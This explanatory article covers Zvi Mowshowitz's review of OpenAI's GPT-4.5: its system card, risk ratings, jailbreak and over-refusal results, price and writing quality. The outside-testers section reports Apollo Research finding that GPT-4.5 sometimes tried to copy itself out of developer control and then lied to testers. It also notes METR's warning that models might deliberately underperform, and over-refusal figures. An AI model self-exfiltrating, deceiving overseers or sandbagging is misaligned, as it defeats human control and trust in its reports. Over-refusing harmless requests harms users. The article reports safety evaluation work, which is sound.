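# Zvi Mowshowitz's review of GPT-4.5 and its system card

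## The release of GPT-4.5 and the review

GPT-4.5 is a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. The American company OpenAI released it on 27 February 2025. It was the largest model the company had trained, but it was slow, very expensive, and worse at mathematics than some of OpenAI's smaller models. Within a day, one early tester had described it as the first model that could really write, and another commentator had called it OpenAI's first big failure. A few days later, Zvi Mowshowitz examined the company's safety report, the price, the test scores and dozens of users' reactions in *On GPT-4.5*, and took neither side.

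### Pretraining, post-training and reasoning

Developers build a language model in stages, and the first and largest is pretraining. The developer collects an enormous body of text, much of it from the public internet, and has the model repeatedly predict what comes next. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make later predictions slightly better. OpenAI also calls this stage unsupervised learning because nobody has to label the text with right answers; the right answer is simply the next word. The resulting model contains a great deal of information about the world, but it makes a poor assistant because it is trained only to continue documents.

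Post-training turns a pretrained model into something people can talk to. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and the model is trained to give more of the kind they prefer. OpenAI used both methods on GPT-4.5, along with new techniques for training a large model on data derived from smaller models, according to its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025).

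Reasoning models go through a further kind of post-training, which Jeremy Kahn (2025) described in the Fortune article *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*. The developer starts from a pretrained model and uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success, to teach it to write out a series of steps that lead to a correct answer. The model writes these steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, before it replies, so each question takes longer and uses more computing power. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini work this way, but GPT-4.5 answers directly. The newsletter article *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reported that OpenAI had not fine-tuned it to reason by generating a chain of thought.

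In the announcement, OpenAI presented pretraining and reasoning as "two axes of intelligence". It said that more pretraining gives a model a more accurate picture of the world and better intuition, while reasoning lets it solve hard problems in science and logic. The company's own numbers fit this fairly well. On AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, o3-mini scored 87.3% and GPT-4.5 scored 36.7%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o3-mini scored 15% and GPT-4.5 scored 62.5%. But o3-mini is a small model as well as a reasoning one, so the SimpleQA gap probably has more to do with size than with reasoning. The podcaster Nathan Labenz, whom Mowshowitz quotes, also concluded from the scores that a small model can learn to reason effectively, but that comprehensive knowledge of the world requires a large one.

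The two axes are also connected in a finished product. A reasoning model builds on what its pretrained base knows, and OpenAI expected models like GPT-4.5 to become a stronger foundation for reasoning. Aaron Levie, whose company Box had tested GPT-4.5 before the launch, took the same view in Axios' *GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025), predicting very large gains from a chain of thought added to an extremely powerful base. The axes are better understood as two places where a developer can spend its computing budget, and with GPT-4.5 OpenAI made a very large bet on the first, pretraining.

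### The launch

OpenAI's internal name for the model was Orion. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It's OpenAI's Biggest Bet Yet*, the company had been hinting at it under that name for more than a year, and people sometimes confused it with GPT-5. That confusion may have had a basis, since two unnamed former employees told Kahn that OpenAI had originally intended Orion to be GPT-5, the successor to the GPT-4 of March 2023, but that it never improved enough across the board to justify the name. Kahn infers that OpenAI chose the smaller number to signal a smaller advance. The former employees' account, though anonymous, would explain why the company released its biggest model with so little fanfare.

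The model may also have been fairly old by then. Mowshowitz repeated speculation that it had finished training in the summer of 2024, and that OpenAI had judged it not worth serving at the time but changed its mind after getting more chips and facing pressure from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He found this plausible. A commenter under *AI #105*, one of his weekly posts, put the date at September or October 2024, citing the model's October 2023 knowledge cut-off and OpenAI's announcement in May 2024 that it was training its next frontier model. The cut-off alone is weak evidence, since GPT-4o has the same one, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out on launch day in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (2025).

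OpenAI called the release a "research preview" and staggered it because of a shortage of GPUs, the chips that run such models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had run out of them and would add tens of thousands the following week. Subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, at $200 a month, got the model immediately, as did developers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models. Plus and Team subscribers were to follow a week later, and companies and universities a week after that. In a post of 4 March, which appears in The Current's *Finally, a GPT 4.5 Review Worth Reading*, Altman said the Plus release would be spread over several days, because giving the model to everyone at once would have meant a very low limit on how much each person could use it.

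In his launch message, Altman gave the good news that GPT-4.5 was the first model that felt to him "like talking to a thoughtful person", and the bad news that it was "a giant, expensive model". He warned that it was not a reasoning model and "won't crush benchmarks", the standard tests developers use to compare their systems, but called it "a different kind of intelligence" with "a magic to it". Kahn thought Altman was trying to lower expectations. Mowshowitz thought Altman was right about the benchmarks and that the warning was not "cope", internet slang for a comforting excuse.

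OpenAI had already described GPT-4.5 as its last model without a chain of thought. Altman had said on 12 February that the next one, GPT-5, would combine quick answers with step-by-step reasoning and would come within "weeks/months". When GPT-4.5 was released, it had to compete with reasoning models, which were already replacing models of its kind.

| Model | What it was in February 2025 | How it stood next to GPT-4.5 |
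|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's general chat model, without reasoning | Weaker on OpenAI's published tests, at a fifteenth to a thirtieth of the price |
| o1 | OpenAI's reasoning model, with a more expensive version called o1-pro | Better on most problems, in the judgment of Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer |
| o3-mini | A small OpenAI reasoning model | Much better at mathematics, much worse at recalling facts |
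| Deep research | An OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports, running on the larger reasoning model o3 | A different tool for a different job, according to Mowshowitz |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, only days old | Better at writing code |
| Grok 3 | The new model of Elon Musk's company xAI | Also the product of a giant amount of computing power, with less to show for it in Mowshowitz's view |

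Of the models released around the same time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the most awkward comparison for GPT-4.5. It could answer immediately or reason at length first, which Altman was promising for GPT-5, and Kahn called it the first released model to do both. He concluded that OpenAI no longer had a clear lead and that, for the moment, Anthropic did.

Along with the model, OpenAI published a system card, a document that reports the safety tests a developer ran on a model and their results. OpenAI's cards also give the model's ratings under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for judging severe risks and deciding whether it may release a model. The GPT-4.5 card originally stated that it "is not a frontier model", meaning a model at the leading edge, but OpenAI deleted that sentence within hours. Mowshowitz accepted the card's safety findings but objected to the sentence.

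### How Mowshowitz works

Mowshowitz writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, and many of its posts also appear on the forum LessWrong. He writes very quickly. A list saved by the feed reader Bored Reading on 11 March 2025 includes four of his posts, on AI, writing and schools, from about four days of the previous week. *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, the announcement of a podcast interview with him, gives a fair idea of what he covers, which is the biggest AI updates since ChatGPT.

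Mowshowitz's reviews of new models usually start with the developer's announcement and the system card, and move on to price and benchmarks. He then quotes people, mostly from the social network X, under headings such as "Positive Reactions" and "Negative Reactions", and gives his verdict after a quotation or a group of them, sometimes in a single line. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI field, called GPT-4.5 "mostly a nothing burger" on the afternoon of its release. Mowshowitz remarked that 3:40pm that day was far too early for an informed opinion, but he conceded much of Marcus's point, since he too found the model's performance outside matters of aesthetics "clearly disappointing".

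The economist Tyler Cowen, the model's biggest admirer in the review, regarded GPT-4.5 as an attempt to improve "on the dimension of aesthetics only". Mowshowitz took his admiration seriously but rejected the theory. He had no doubt that OpenAI had been trying to improve everything at once and had hoped for more. When another user called the model undercooked, Mowshowitz answered that GPT-4o was overbaked. He thought OpenAI had tuned the older model so hard for practical purposes that it had lost something important. He also ran small experiments. GPT-4.5 was the first model he had asked to help edit its own review, and he reported that it was "(slightly) helpful".

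This method gives later readers a record of first reactions, including hostile ones, alongside the reviewer's reasoning. It is not a fair sample, because the people quoted are those who post about AI within days of a launch, and Mowshowitz chooses among them. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *On GPT-4.5* was surprised that he had left out several threads by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, which the commenter considered the clearest examples of the model's superior writing. The number of people quoted also makes it easy to lose track of who is speaking. The Current's summary of the review mistakenly credited Cowen with Altman's line about talking to a thoughtful person.

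Mowshowitz's tone shifted a little around the launch. In *AI #105*, which appeared at about the time of the launch, he still wrote that GPT-4.5 would arrive "soon", and he expected deep research to improve rapidly once OpenAI built the new model into it. (The commenter who had tried to date the model replied that nobody outside the company knew whether o3 was already based on GPT-4.5.) The review followed in the first days of March. The latest date on any reaction in it is 28 February, and The Current was recommending it by about 5 March. He opened the next weekly post, *AI #106*, published on about 6 March, by declaring that this had been GPT-4.5 week. He now wrote that the model "isn’t that much progress, but it definitely has its charms". He has since kept the same routine but expanded it. In April 2026 he gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 three separate posts in *Don't Worry About the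 Vase*, the first of them on its model card, another name for a system card.

### A "Secret Third Thing"

Mowshowitz opened the review by asking whether GPT-4.5 was an impressive step forward in intelligence, an expensive and slow disappointment, or something else. His "tentative conclusion" was "Secret Third Thing", an internet joke for an answer that was not among the options. He meant that GPT-4.5 was a different sort of product, with advantages that the usual comparisons did not show. He listed verbal intelligence, adapting to context, detailed knowledge and "a kind of abstract writing skill". He also thought it had better "taste", the word he and other admirers used for a quality of writing and judgment that they perceived in the model but could not measure.

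This verdict is hard to check, and Mowshowitz knew it. He wrote of what made the model unique, "I recognize it but can't even find precise words for it." A reader who tried GPT-4.5 and noticed nothing special couldn't tell whether the quality was absent or they had missed it.

Mowshowitz's practical advice is much firmer. He advises against using GPT-4.5 for coding, for tasks that need a reasoning model, or as a substitute for deep research. He thinks it suits people who talk to a model directly or read what it writes, especially when the writing matters or the question depends on obscure knowledge. He considers the price no obstacle for these uses. He suggests giving it a new "place in your rotation" while still using other models for other jobs. For example, the writer Eleanor Konik had found GPT-4.5 worse than o1-pro at outlining a fifty-chapter book. Mowshowitz suggested that outlining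 is really a reasoning problem, so an author might have a reasoning model write the outline and GPT-4.5 write the text.

His own habits a few days later roughly matched the advice. In *AI #106* he reported using mostly a mix of deep research, the search engine Perplexity, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and he used Sonnet for all his coding. He wrote that he had not recently been using two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-pro and the stronger setting of o3-mini, and that this was "probably my mistake".

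## What he made of the system card

Mowshowitz covered safety in a few paragraphs near the top of the review, which begin "We get to be brief on this one." OpenAI had found no significant increase in risk over its existing models, and Mowshowitz wrote, "I buy it." Most of his remarks on the card are a line long and include no figures. The card's tables support some of them better than others.

### OpenAI's rules for releasing a model

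GPT-4.5's risk ratings follow the first version of OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which was still in force in February 2025. It covers only catastrophes, which OpenAI defined as hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm or death to many people. The company tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Model autonomy is a model's ability to act for itself over many steps, for example to acquire money or copy itself to another computer.

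Each category has four levels: low, medium, high and critical. In persuasion, a model rated low writes about as convincingly as a low-quality article, and one rated medium matches ordinary human writing, such as a newspaper op-ed. A model rated high could sway opinion across a whole country, and one rated critical could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. In CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats), medium means that the model gives experts real help in recreating a known threat. High means that it can give the same help to someone with only basic training, or can help an expert develop a new threat.

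OpenAI committed to testing each model both without safeguards, in the most dangerous form its staff could produce, and with safeguards such as trained refusals. It could release a model only if every risk category was rated medium or below after safeguards, and could continue developing one only if every category was rated high or below. A Safety Advisory Group appointed by OpenAI's leadership reviewed the results and made a recommendation. The leadership made the final decision, with or without the group's advice, and the board could reverse it.

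Mowshowitz had reviewed this policy when it was new, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. He was very happy that it existed but found it vague in several places. He also wrote that it "relies upon honoring its spirit and not gaming the metrics", a worry he had again with GPT-4.5.

### The ratings and the results behind them

The scorecard in OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, the web page accompanying the full document, rates the model medium for CBRN and persuasion and low for cybersecurity and model autonomy. Mowshowitz called this "actively a step down from the reasoning models", with the last two scores falling from medium back to low. Whether that is accurate depends on which reasoning model he meant.

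| Category | o1 | o3-mini | Deep research | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Persuasion | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Cybersecurity | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Model autonomy | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |

GPT-4.5 has the same ratings as o1, whose ratings appear in The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons*. In January 2025, o3-mini became the first model to reach medium on autonomy, but OpenAI still rated it low on cybersecurity. Only deep research had reached medium on both. According to OpenAI's *deep research system card*, published two days before GPT-4.5 came out, deep research was the first model to reach medium on cybersecurity. So Mowshowitz was right about the newest models, but GPT-4.5 had only returned to o1's ratings.

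GPT-4.5 did much worse than deep research on OpenAI's hacking tests. These are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find hidden text. OpenAI (2025) reported in the full card that GPT-4.5, given twelve attempts at each exercise, solved 53% of those at high-school level, 16% at college level and 2% at professional level. Deep research, without web access, solved 82%, 55% and 47%.

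The low rating for autonomy is more debatable. GPT-4.5 completed 40% of a set of tasks that involve acquiring resources, about half of deep research's score. But the framework's definition of medium also covers a model that can carry out well-specified coding tasks in a small, self-contained project. GPT-4.5 solved 79% of the coding problems from OpenAI's job interviews, which might have been enough to meet that definition on a plain reading. OpenAI could still have released the model with a medium rating.

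GPT-4.5's biology results depended a lot on the form of the question. On multiple-choice questions about problems in virology experiments, it scored 56%, above the human average of 40%. When it had to explain in its own words how to fix a faulty laboratory procedure, it scored 18%, against a median of 42% for scientists with doctorates. On long questions about creating a biological threat, the version without safeguards scored between 0% and 59% depending on the stage of the process, and the released version scored 0% at every stage because it refused to answer. OpenAI concluded that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, which is the definition of medium risk.

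OpenAI could only partly assess the risk from nuclear weapons because it had tested the model without classified information. Mowshowitz took this as a reason to involve the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, though OpenAI itself named the Department of Energy.

GPT-4.5's most striking results were in persuasion. In a game called MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get money from another model that has supposedly just received $100. GPT-4o played the victim in 1,000 conversations with each con artist. GPT-4.5 got paid in 57% of them, the highest rate of any model tested, partly because its strategy was to ask for only two or three dollars. Deep research got paid less often but took more money in total. In MakeMeSay, the manipulating model has to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword without arousing suspicion. GPT-4.5 succeeded 72% of the time. Deep research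 succeeded 24% of the time, less often than GPT-4o did as the manipulator.

Mowshowitz saw "noticeable steps up in persuasion, but nothing too worrisome". These games can't show whether he was right. The framework defines its levels by the effect on people, but the target in both games was an older, weaker language model. A 72% success rate against GPT-4o doesn't show how close GPT-4.5 came to the high level, at which OpenAI could not have released it. OpenAI partly conceded this in the card, writing that it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion in the real world. The influence operations it had detected on its own platform often worked through repeated exposure or emotional reliance, and neither game tests for those.

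### Jailbreaks, refusals and invented facts

"It's easy to jailbreak, but that's fully expected," Mowshowitz wrote. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. Using StrongReject, an academic collection of jailbreaks, OpenAI scored each model's safety against the most effective 10% of techniques for each prompt. GPT-4.5 scored 0.34 out of 1, close to GPT-4o's 0.37 and far below o1's 0.87. On jailbreaks written by human testers, GPT-4.5 scored 0.99 and the other two models scored 0.97. Only the StrongReject result supports his remark, but it is the better guide to what a determined attacker could do, because such a person keeps trying until a technique works.

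He was also right to expect it. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to work through its safety policies before they answer, which makes them harder to trick, but GPT-4.5 is not a reasoning model. It gave safe answers to only 51% and 46% of the prompts in two harder sets, which OpenAI had built from attacks on o3-mini and deep research. OpenAI reused those sets instead of having people attack GPT-4.5 directly, saying that its models still did badly on them. Mowshowitz did not discuss this choice. It was a reasonable way to save effort, but attacks on other models are a poor way to find weaknesses specific to a new one.

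He also saw "some signs in the tests of potential over-refusals, perhaps?", meaning refusals of harmless requests. The signs are faint for text. GPT-4.5 complied with 71% of the harmless requests in OpenAI's standard set, the same as GPT-4o, and did slightly worse than GPT-4o on a published set of innocent questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. The evidence is stronger for images than his "perhaps" implies. GPT-4.5 complied with only 31% of harmless requests that combined text and a picture, compared with 48% for GPT-4o and 96% for o1. The prompts are designed to touch on sensitive subjects, so ordinary users would have met far fewer refusals.

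Mowshowitz also wrote that hallucinations, the false statements a model presents as fact, were "relatively rare". On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, GPT-4.5 answered 78% correctly and hallucinated on 19%. o1 hallucinated about as often, on 20%, but answered only 55% correctly. Still, hallucinations at a 19% rate are rare only in relative terms, and on SimpleQA GPT-4.5's rate was 37.1%.

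The improvement over GPT-4o looks much bigger in the card than it probably was. OpenAI listed GPT-4o with 28% correct and 52% hallucinated, but the o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024) and the deep research card both gave it 50% and 30%. In the o1 card, 28% and 52% are the figures for GPT-4o mini, a smaller model. OpenAI described the GPT-4o in the new table as its most recent public update, so the model may really have become worse. But a copying error is more likely, because both numbers match exactly. In that case, the hallucination rate fell to 19% from 30%, not 52%.

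### The outside testers

Two independent organisations also examined the model before its release. One of them, Apollo Research, tested it for scheming, which means pursuing a goal by deceiving the people in charge. Apollo gave GPT-4.5 a goal, told it to pursue that goal strongly, and put it in situations where scheming was the most effective way to succeed. The model did not scheme on three of the six tests, whereas o1 had schemed on all six. On one of the other three, Apollo also gave the model a private scratchpad and told it to be creative and proactive. In 2% of cases on that test, GPT-4.5 tried to copy itself out of the developer's control, which researchers call self-exfiltration, and then deceived the testers when they asked about it.

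Apollo concluded that GPT-4.5 carried less risk of scheming than o1. Mowshowitz quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of advanced AI, to explain why a 2% rate is still a concern, even under such artificial instructions. Yudkowsky argued that an engineer understands why "a tiny leak in a dam is a big deal" even though no flood is likely next week. The leak shows that the dam does not hold water as its builders intended, and the pressure behind it will grow. On this view, the low rate matters less than the fact that training had left the behaviour possible, because more capable models would soon follow.

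Mowshowitz agreed that people should worry about the 2%, but added that it was "not additionally concerning beyond what we should have already learned". Anyone who had taken in o1's results already knew that OpenAI's models could do such things under pressure, so a milder case of the same behaviour was no reason for more alarm. This argument works for the comparison with o1 but is weaker for GPT-4o, which Apollo scored lower on scheming than GPT-4.5. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, so scheming ability may rise with model size alone. That possibility was worth mentioning in the review, although a single pair of models, which also differ in their later training, can't establish it.

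METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI models work on their own, had access to an earlier version of GPT-4.5 for seven days. It estimated the model's "time horizon" at about 30 minutes, meaning that the model completes tasks that would take a skilled person that long about half the time. The result lay between those of GPT-4o and o1. METR ran the model in software tuned for o1, so the model might have performed somewhat better with a better set-up. OpenAI also gave METR some of its internal test results and helped to interpret them, which METR considered promising. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists the work as a partnership with OpenAI and adds that METR accepts no payment for it.

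The METR section of the card also contains a warning that outsiders can give only "limited safety assurances" by testing a fully trained model. A model might deliberately underperform, or testers might fail to bring out abilities that users later find. For stronger assurances, a developer would also have to let outsiders test the model during training. OpenAI similarly cautioned that its own risk tests gave a lower bound on what the model could do. These cautions weaken any verdict of "no new risks", including Mowshowitz's, but they apply equally to every other model OpenAI had released.

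### "Not a frontier model"

Mowshowitz's one real complaint was about the sentence that OpenAI deleted within hours. The card's account of the risk tests had begun with "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model, but it is OpenAI's largest LLM" (large language model). The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who writes about existential risk, objected to this, and Mowshowitz took up the objection. The card was public before the launch broadcast, and according to Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, the version in the launch announcement no longer had the line.

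Whether the sentence was false depends on the meaning of "frontier". OpenAI added that GPT-4.5 brought no "net-new frontier capabilities" beyond those of its reasoning models, and that it scored below o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of the risk tests. If a frontier model is one of the most capable, that is a fair argument, but it leaves out GPT-4.5's success rates in both persuasion games, which were the best, and persuasion was one of the four risks OpenAI was tracking. If a frontier model is one that took the most computing power to train, the sentence was wrong. OpenAI's presenters had said in the launch broadcast that the model was "really at the frontier of unsupervised learning". Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, noted that the public had never had a larger model to test, and called it a frontier model, though not an exciting one.

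The label matters because, as Mowshowitz pointed out, some of OpenAI's safety promises apply only to frontier models. He did not list those promises, but the best-known are the voluntary commitments that OpenAI and other companies made at the White House in July 2023. OpenAI says in its Preparedness Framework that the framework helps it keep them. The commitments that concern particular models cover only models more powerful overall than any already released. If a company decides for itself which of its models are at the frontier, it can control when its promises apply.

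The label did little harm in GPT-4.5's case, since OpenAI tested the model and published the results anyway, but it set a dangerous precedent. A company could train a much larger model, find that it did poorly on the usual tests, declare it behind the frontier and skip the precautions, even though its size might give it abilities that those tests miss. Mowshowitz therefore asked for an official statement that GPT-4.5 was a frontier model and that OpenAI would automatically treat any future model as one if it used more computing power than its predecessors. OpenAI's deletion of the sentence provided neither assurance.

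The second request had a precedent in OpenAI's 2023 framework, which already committed the company to repeat its risk tests whenever effective compute (which counts better algorithms as well as more arithmetic) more than doubled. That rule applied whether or not anyone called the model a frontier model, and Mowshowitz was in effect asking OpenAI to extend the same principle to its other promises.

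### The framework after April 2025

OpenAI does not appear to have given either assurance, and its next policy moved further from the second. On 15 April 2025, less than seven weeks after launching GPT-4.5, the company replaced the beta with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The new version covers "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to release, such as o1 and o3. It does not define the term by computing power, and it drops the rule about doublings of effective compute. When it is unclear whether the policy covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

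Legislators have since provided part of what Mowshowitz wanted. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* adopts the definition of a frontier model in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and also covers models that European law treats as posing systemic risk. Both laws use the amount of training computation as a test, but their thresholds are fixed, while his would have risen each time OpenAI set a new record for training computation.

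In the revision, OpenAI also dropped the low and medium ratings, which it said had played no practical part in its preparedness work, and kept only high and critical. Under the new version, GPT-4.5's "step down" from medium to low would not have appeared. The company now tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of subjects for further research, partly because studying them fully requires classified information.

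Persuasion is on neither list. OpenAI reasoned that the framework covers severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or economic losses as large as those in the 2023 definition, and that persuasion does not meet its criteria. It said it would address persuasion through its rules against political manipulation and its investigations of misuse, and that many of the remedies had to come from society at large. That is a defensible reading of the evidence, given how little the two games showed about human beings. Dropping persuasion also removed the only rule in the framework under which persuasive ability alone could have stopped a release.

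Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised OpenAI for publishing the new version and for its clearer categories, while Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models and accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". The first models released under the new rules were o3 and o4-mini. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the advisory group found that neither reached the high level in any of the three remaining categories.

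## Whether the model was worth its price

Mowshowitz wrote more about GPT-4.5's price than about its safety, because the price had prompted many complaints and jokes. OpenAI charges developers by the token, usually a short word or part of a longer one, and charges more for tokens the model writes (output) than for tokens it reads (input). GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. Willison listed GPT-4o at $2.50 and $10, and o1 at $15 and $60. GPT-4.5 cost 500 times as much as GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's cheapest model, for input and 250 times as much for output.

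### "Approximately zero dollars"

Mowshowitz argued that anyone who reads the output themselves should choose the best model for the job, because $200 a month or $150 per million tokens is "approximately zero dollars" next to what a person would charge for the same work. "Stop whining about the relative price," he wrote. "The absolute price is dirt cheap." The argument applies only if GPT-4.5 suits the task and the user isn't broke. When someone winced at a cost of eleven dollars, he agreed that this was a lot in relative terms and said it depended on the use.

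Some arithmetic supports him. A million tokens of English is roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. GPT-4.5's output therefore cost about $3 per hour of reading.

Input also adds to the cost. If a user pastes in a 10,000-token document and gets back a 2,000-token answer, GPT-4.5 costs 75 cents for the input and 30 cents for the output, or $1.05 in all, while GPT-4o costs 4.5 cents. With o1 the visible text costs 27 cents, but OpenAI also bills for the chain of thought as output, so 13,000 tokens of reasoning would bring the total to $1.05 as well. Willison paid $2.11 to have GPT-4.5 summarise a 324-comment discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, which would have cost about eight cents at GPT-4o's rates.

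GPT-4o is also practically free compared with human labour, so that comparison alone doesn't justify GPT-4.5's higher price. For someone whose time is worth $60 an hour, a better answer justifies an extra dollar if it saves one minute, so Mowshowitz's conclusion holds if GPT-4.5 is better at the task. But the model was also slow. Willison's summary took 154 seconds, and at $60 an hour that wait costs more than the $2.11 charge, unless the user does something else in the meantime. Interconnects found the speed tolerable and planned to keep using the model for its reliability, but judged it "not worth paying more for" when o1-pro and OpenAI's other paid products offered far more value.

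The argument fails when software makes requests in bulk. A company that handles 1,000 such conversations a day would pay $1,050 a day for GPT-4.5 and $45 for GPT-4o, or about $383,000 and $16,000 a year. A customer paying $20 a month would use up that fee in nineteen GPT-4.5 conversations. Longer conversations cost more because the software resends the earlier text with every new message, although OpenAI charged half the input rate for text it had recently processed. At this scale, the company needs an improvement that its customers will notice and pay for, and in jobs such as sorting emails there may be nobody reading the output.

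GPT-4o was also an unusually cheap model to compare GPT-4.5 with. As Interconnects pointed out, the largest version of the original GPT-4 had cost $60 and $120 per million tokens, not far below GPT-4.5. OpenAI then released GPT-4 Turbo at $10 and $30 in November 2023, and GPT-4o six months later. Interconnects expected the price of models like GPT-4.5 to fall in the same way. Prices did fall, but with the release of newer models. In August 2026, the *OpenAI* page of the price tracker ChangeRadar listed GPT-5.5, which it called the flagship, at $5 and $30. The exchange that cost $1.05 on GPT-4.5 would cost 11 cents on GPT-5.5.

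### What the extra money bought

GPT-4.5 scored higher than GPT-4o on every test OpenAI published. The largest gains were in factual knowledge and in competition mathematics, where GPT-4o had scored only 9.3%. The small reasoning model o3-mini, run at its stronger setting, still did better than GPT-4.5 on several tests.

| Test | What it measures | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
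| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15% |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| MMMLU | General knowledge in many languages | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing faults in real software | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond | Freelance programming jobs | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 also beat OpenAI's larger reasoning model, o1, which answered 47% of SimpleQA questions correctly. But GPT-4.5 was no better at admitting ignorance. Its correct answers and hallucinations add up to 99.6% of the questions, so it almost never declined to answer, while o1 hallucinated on 44% and gave no answer on about 9%. GPT-4.5 hallucinated less often because it knew more. When it didn't know the answer, it would still usually give a confident wrong one.

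Mowshowitz advised against using the model for code and called it "vastly worse than Sonnet" on SWE-Bench Verified. The other programming results are less one-sided. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance jobs with real fees, OpenAI calculated that GPT-4.5 successfully completed jobs worth $186,125, against $89,625 for o3-mini. Scott Wu, whose company Cognition makes a coding agent, said that GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had similar overall scores on the company's internal benchmark. GPT-4.5 did better on tasks involving program architecture or interactions between systems, while Sonnet did better at writing and editing code. But Sonnet cost between a tenth and a twenty-fifth as much, so Mowshowitz's advice was sound for most programmers even on Wu's results.

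OpenAI also had human testers compare GPT-4.5's answers with GPT-4o's. They preferred GPT-4.5 on 63.2% of professional queries and on about 57% of queries in the two other categories. Mowshowitz thought these rates "not actually that high" and the effects subtle. Labenz, on the other hand, warned against underestimating 63%, and converted it into "almost 100" points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. If one side wins a share *p* of its contests, its lead in Elo points is:

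400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*))

GPT-4.5's 63.2% win rate over GPT-4o on professional queries gives 94 points. Labenz recalled that GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by only 70 to 30, which gives 147. The step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 was therefore nearly two-thirds as large as one widely remembered as a breakthrough. However, Labenz's comparison used the most favourable of the three categories. A 57% win rate gives only about 49 points, a third of the earlier step.

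Win rates also don't show how large the differences are. A 57% win rate could mean that testers clearly preferred GPT-4.5 on 14% of queries and chose at random on the rest, or that it was very slightly better on everything. Mowshowitz wanted to see the results with an "about the same" button, which would help to separate these cases. The difference matters to buyers because, in the first case, someone whose queries fell in that 14% would get a lot for their money.

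### Writing and Karpathy's polls

Admirers thought the difference was mainly in the writing. Cowen said GPT-4.5 had made him laugh more that week than any human had. A user called Prakash put its writing near the 99th percentile of humans but said this was still not very useful, because people mostly read authors far above that level. Mowshowitz thought the figure was "not crazy", since most people write terribly. Other users were less impressed. One ranked its creative samples above GPT-4o's but below those of Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, and another complained that it buried its real insights in flattery.

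Even Mowshowitz tried to correct GPT-4.5's style. He asked it whether its prose would improve if he told it to avoid anything like "Dr. Elara Voss", a name chatbots often give fictional characters. It recommended the idea and put the success rate at about 75%, apparently without any basis. He added a shortened version of the request to his standing instructions.

Cowen's argument also gives buyers less cause to pay than his enthusiasm suggests. He described the model's aesthetic quality as one input in a "nearly fixed proportions production function", which means that increasing it achieves little unless the other inputs increase too. He expected the model to be amazing once OpenAI combined it with reasoning, but nobody could buy that combination in February 2025.

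Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and a founding member of OpenAI, compared the writing of GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o by giving both the same five prompts. He posted the paired answers on X without saying which model wrote which, and let people vote. GPT-4o won four of the five rounds. Blockchain News' *Comparative Analysis of User Preferences Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5* (2025) lists GPT-4.5's share of the vote as 56%, 43% and 35% in the first three rounds, so the first must have been its only win.

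Mowshowitz judged the same five pairs and agreed with the public on all but one, so he preferred the older model three times. Those three times, he thought both answers were bad and picked the one that seemed "modestly less awful". He then asked Claude which model had written each answer, which one the public would prefer and which was better, and found its guesses "pretty random on all counts". He called this "a super disappointing result".

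Five prompts are too few to show that GPT-4o was the better writer, since a fair coin tossed five times lands heads at most once nearly a fifth of the time. But the polls are evidence against the claim that GPT-4.5 was obviously better, and Mowshowitz's own choices are evidence against his earlier claim that it had better taste.

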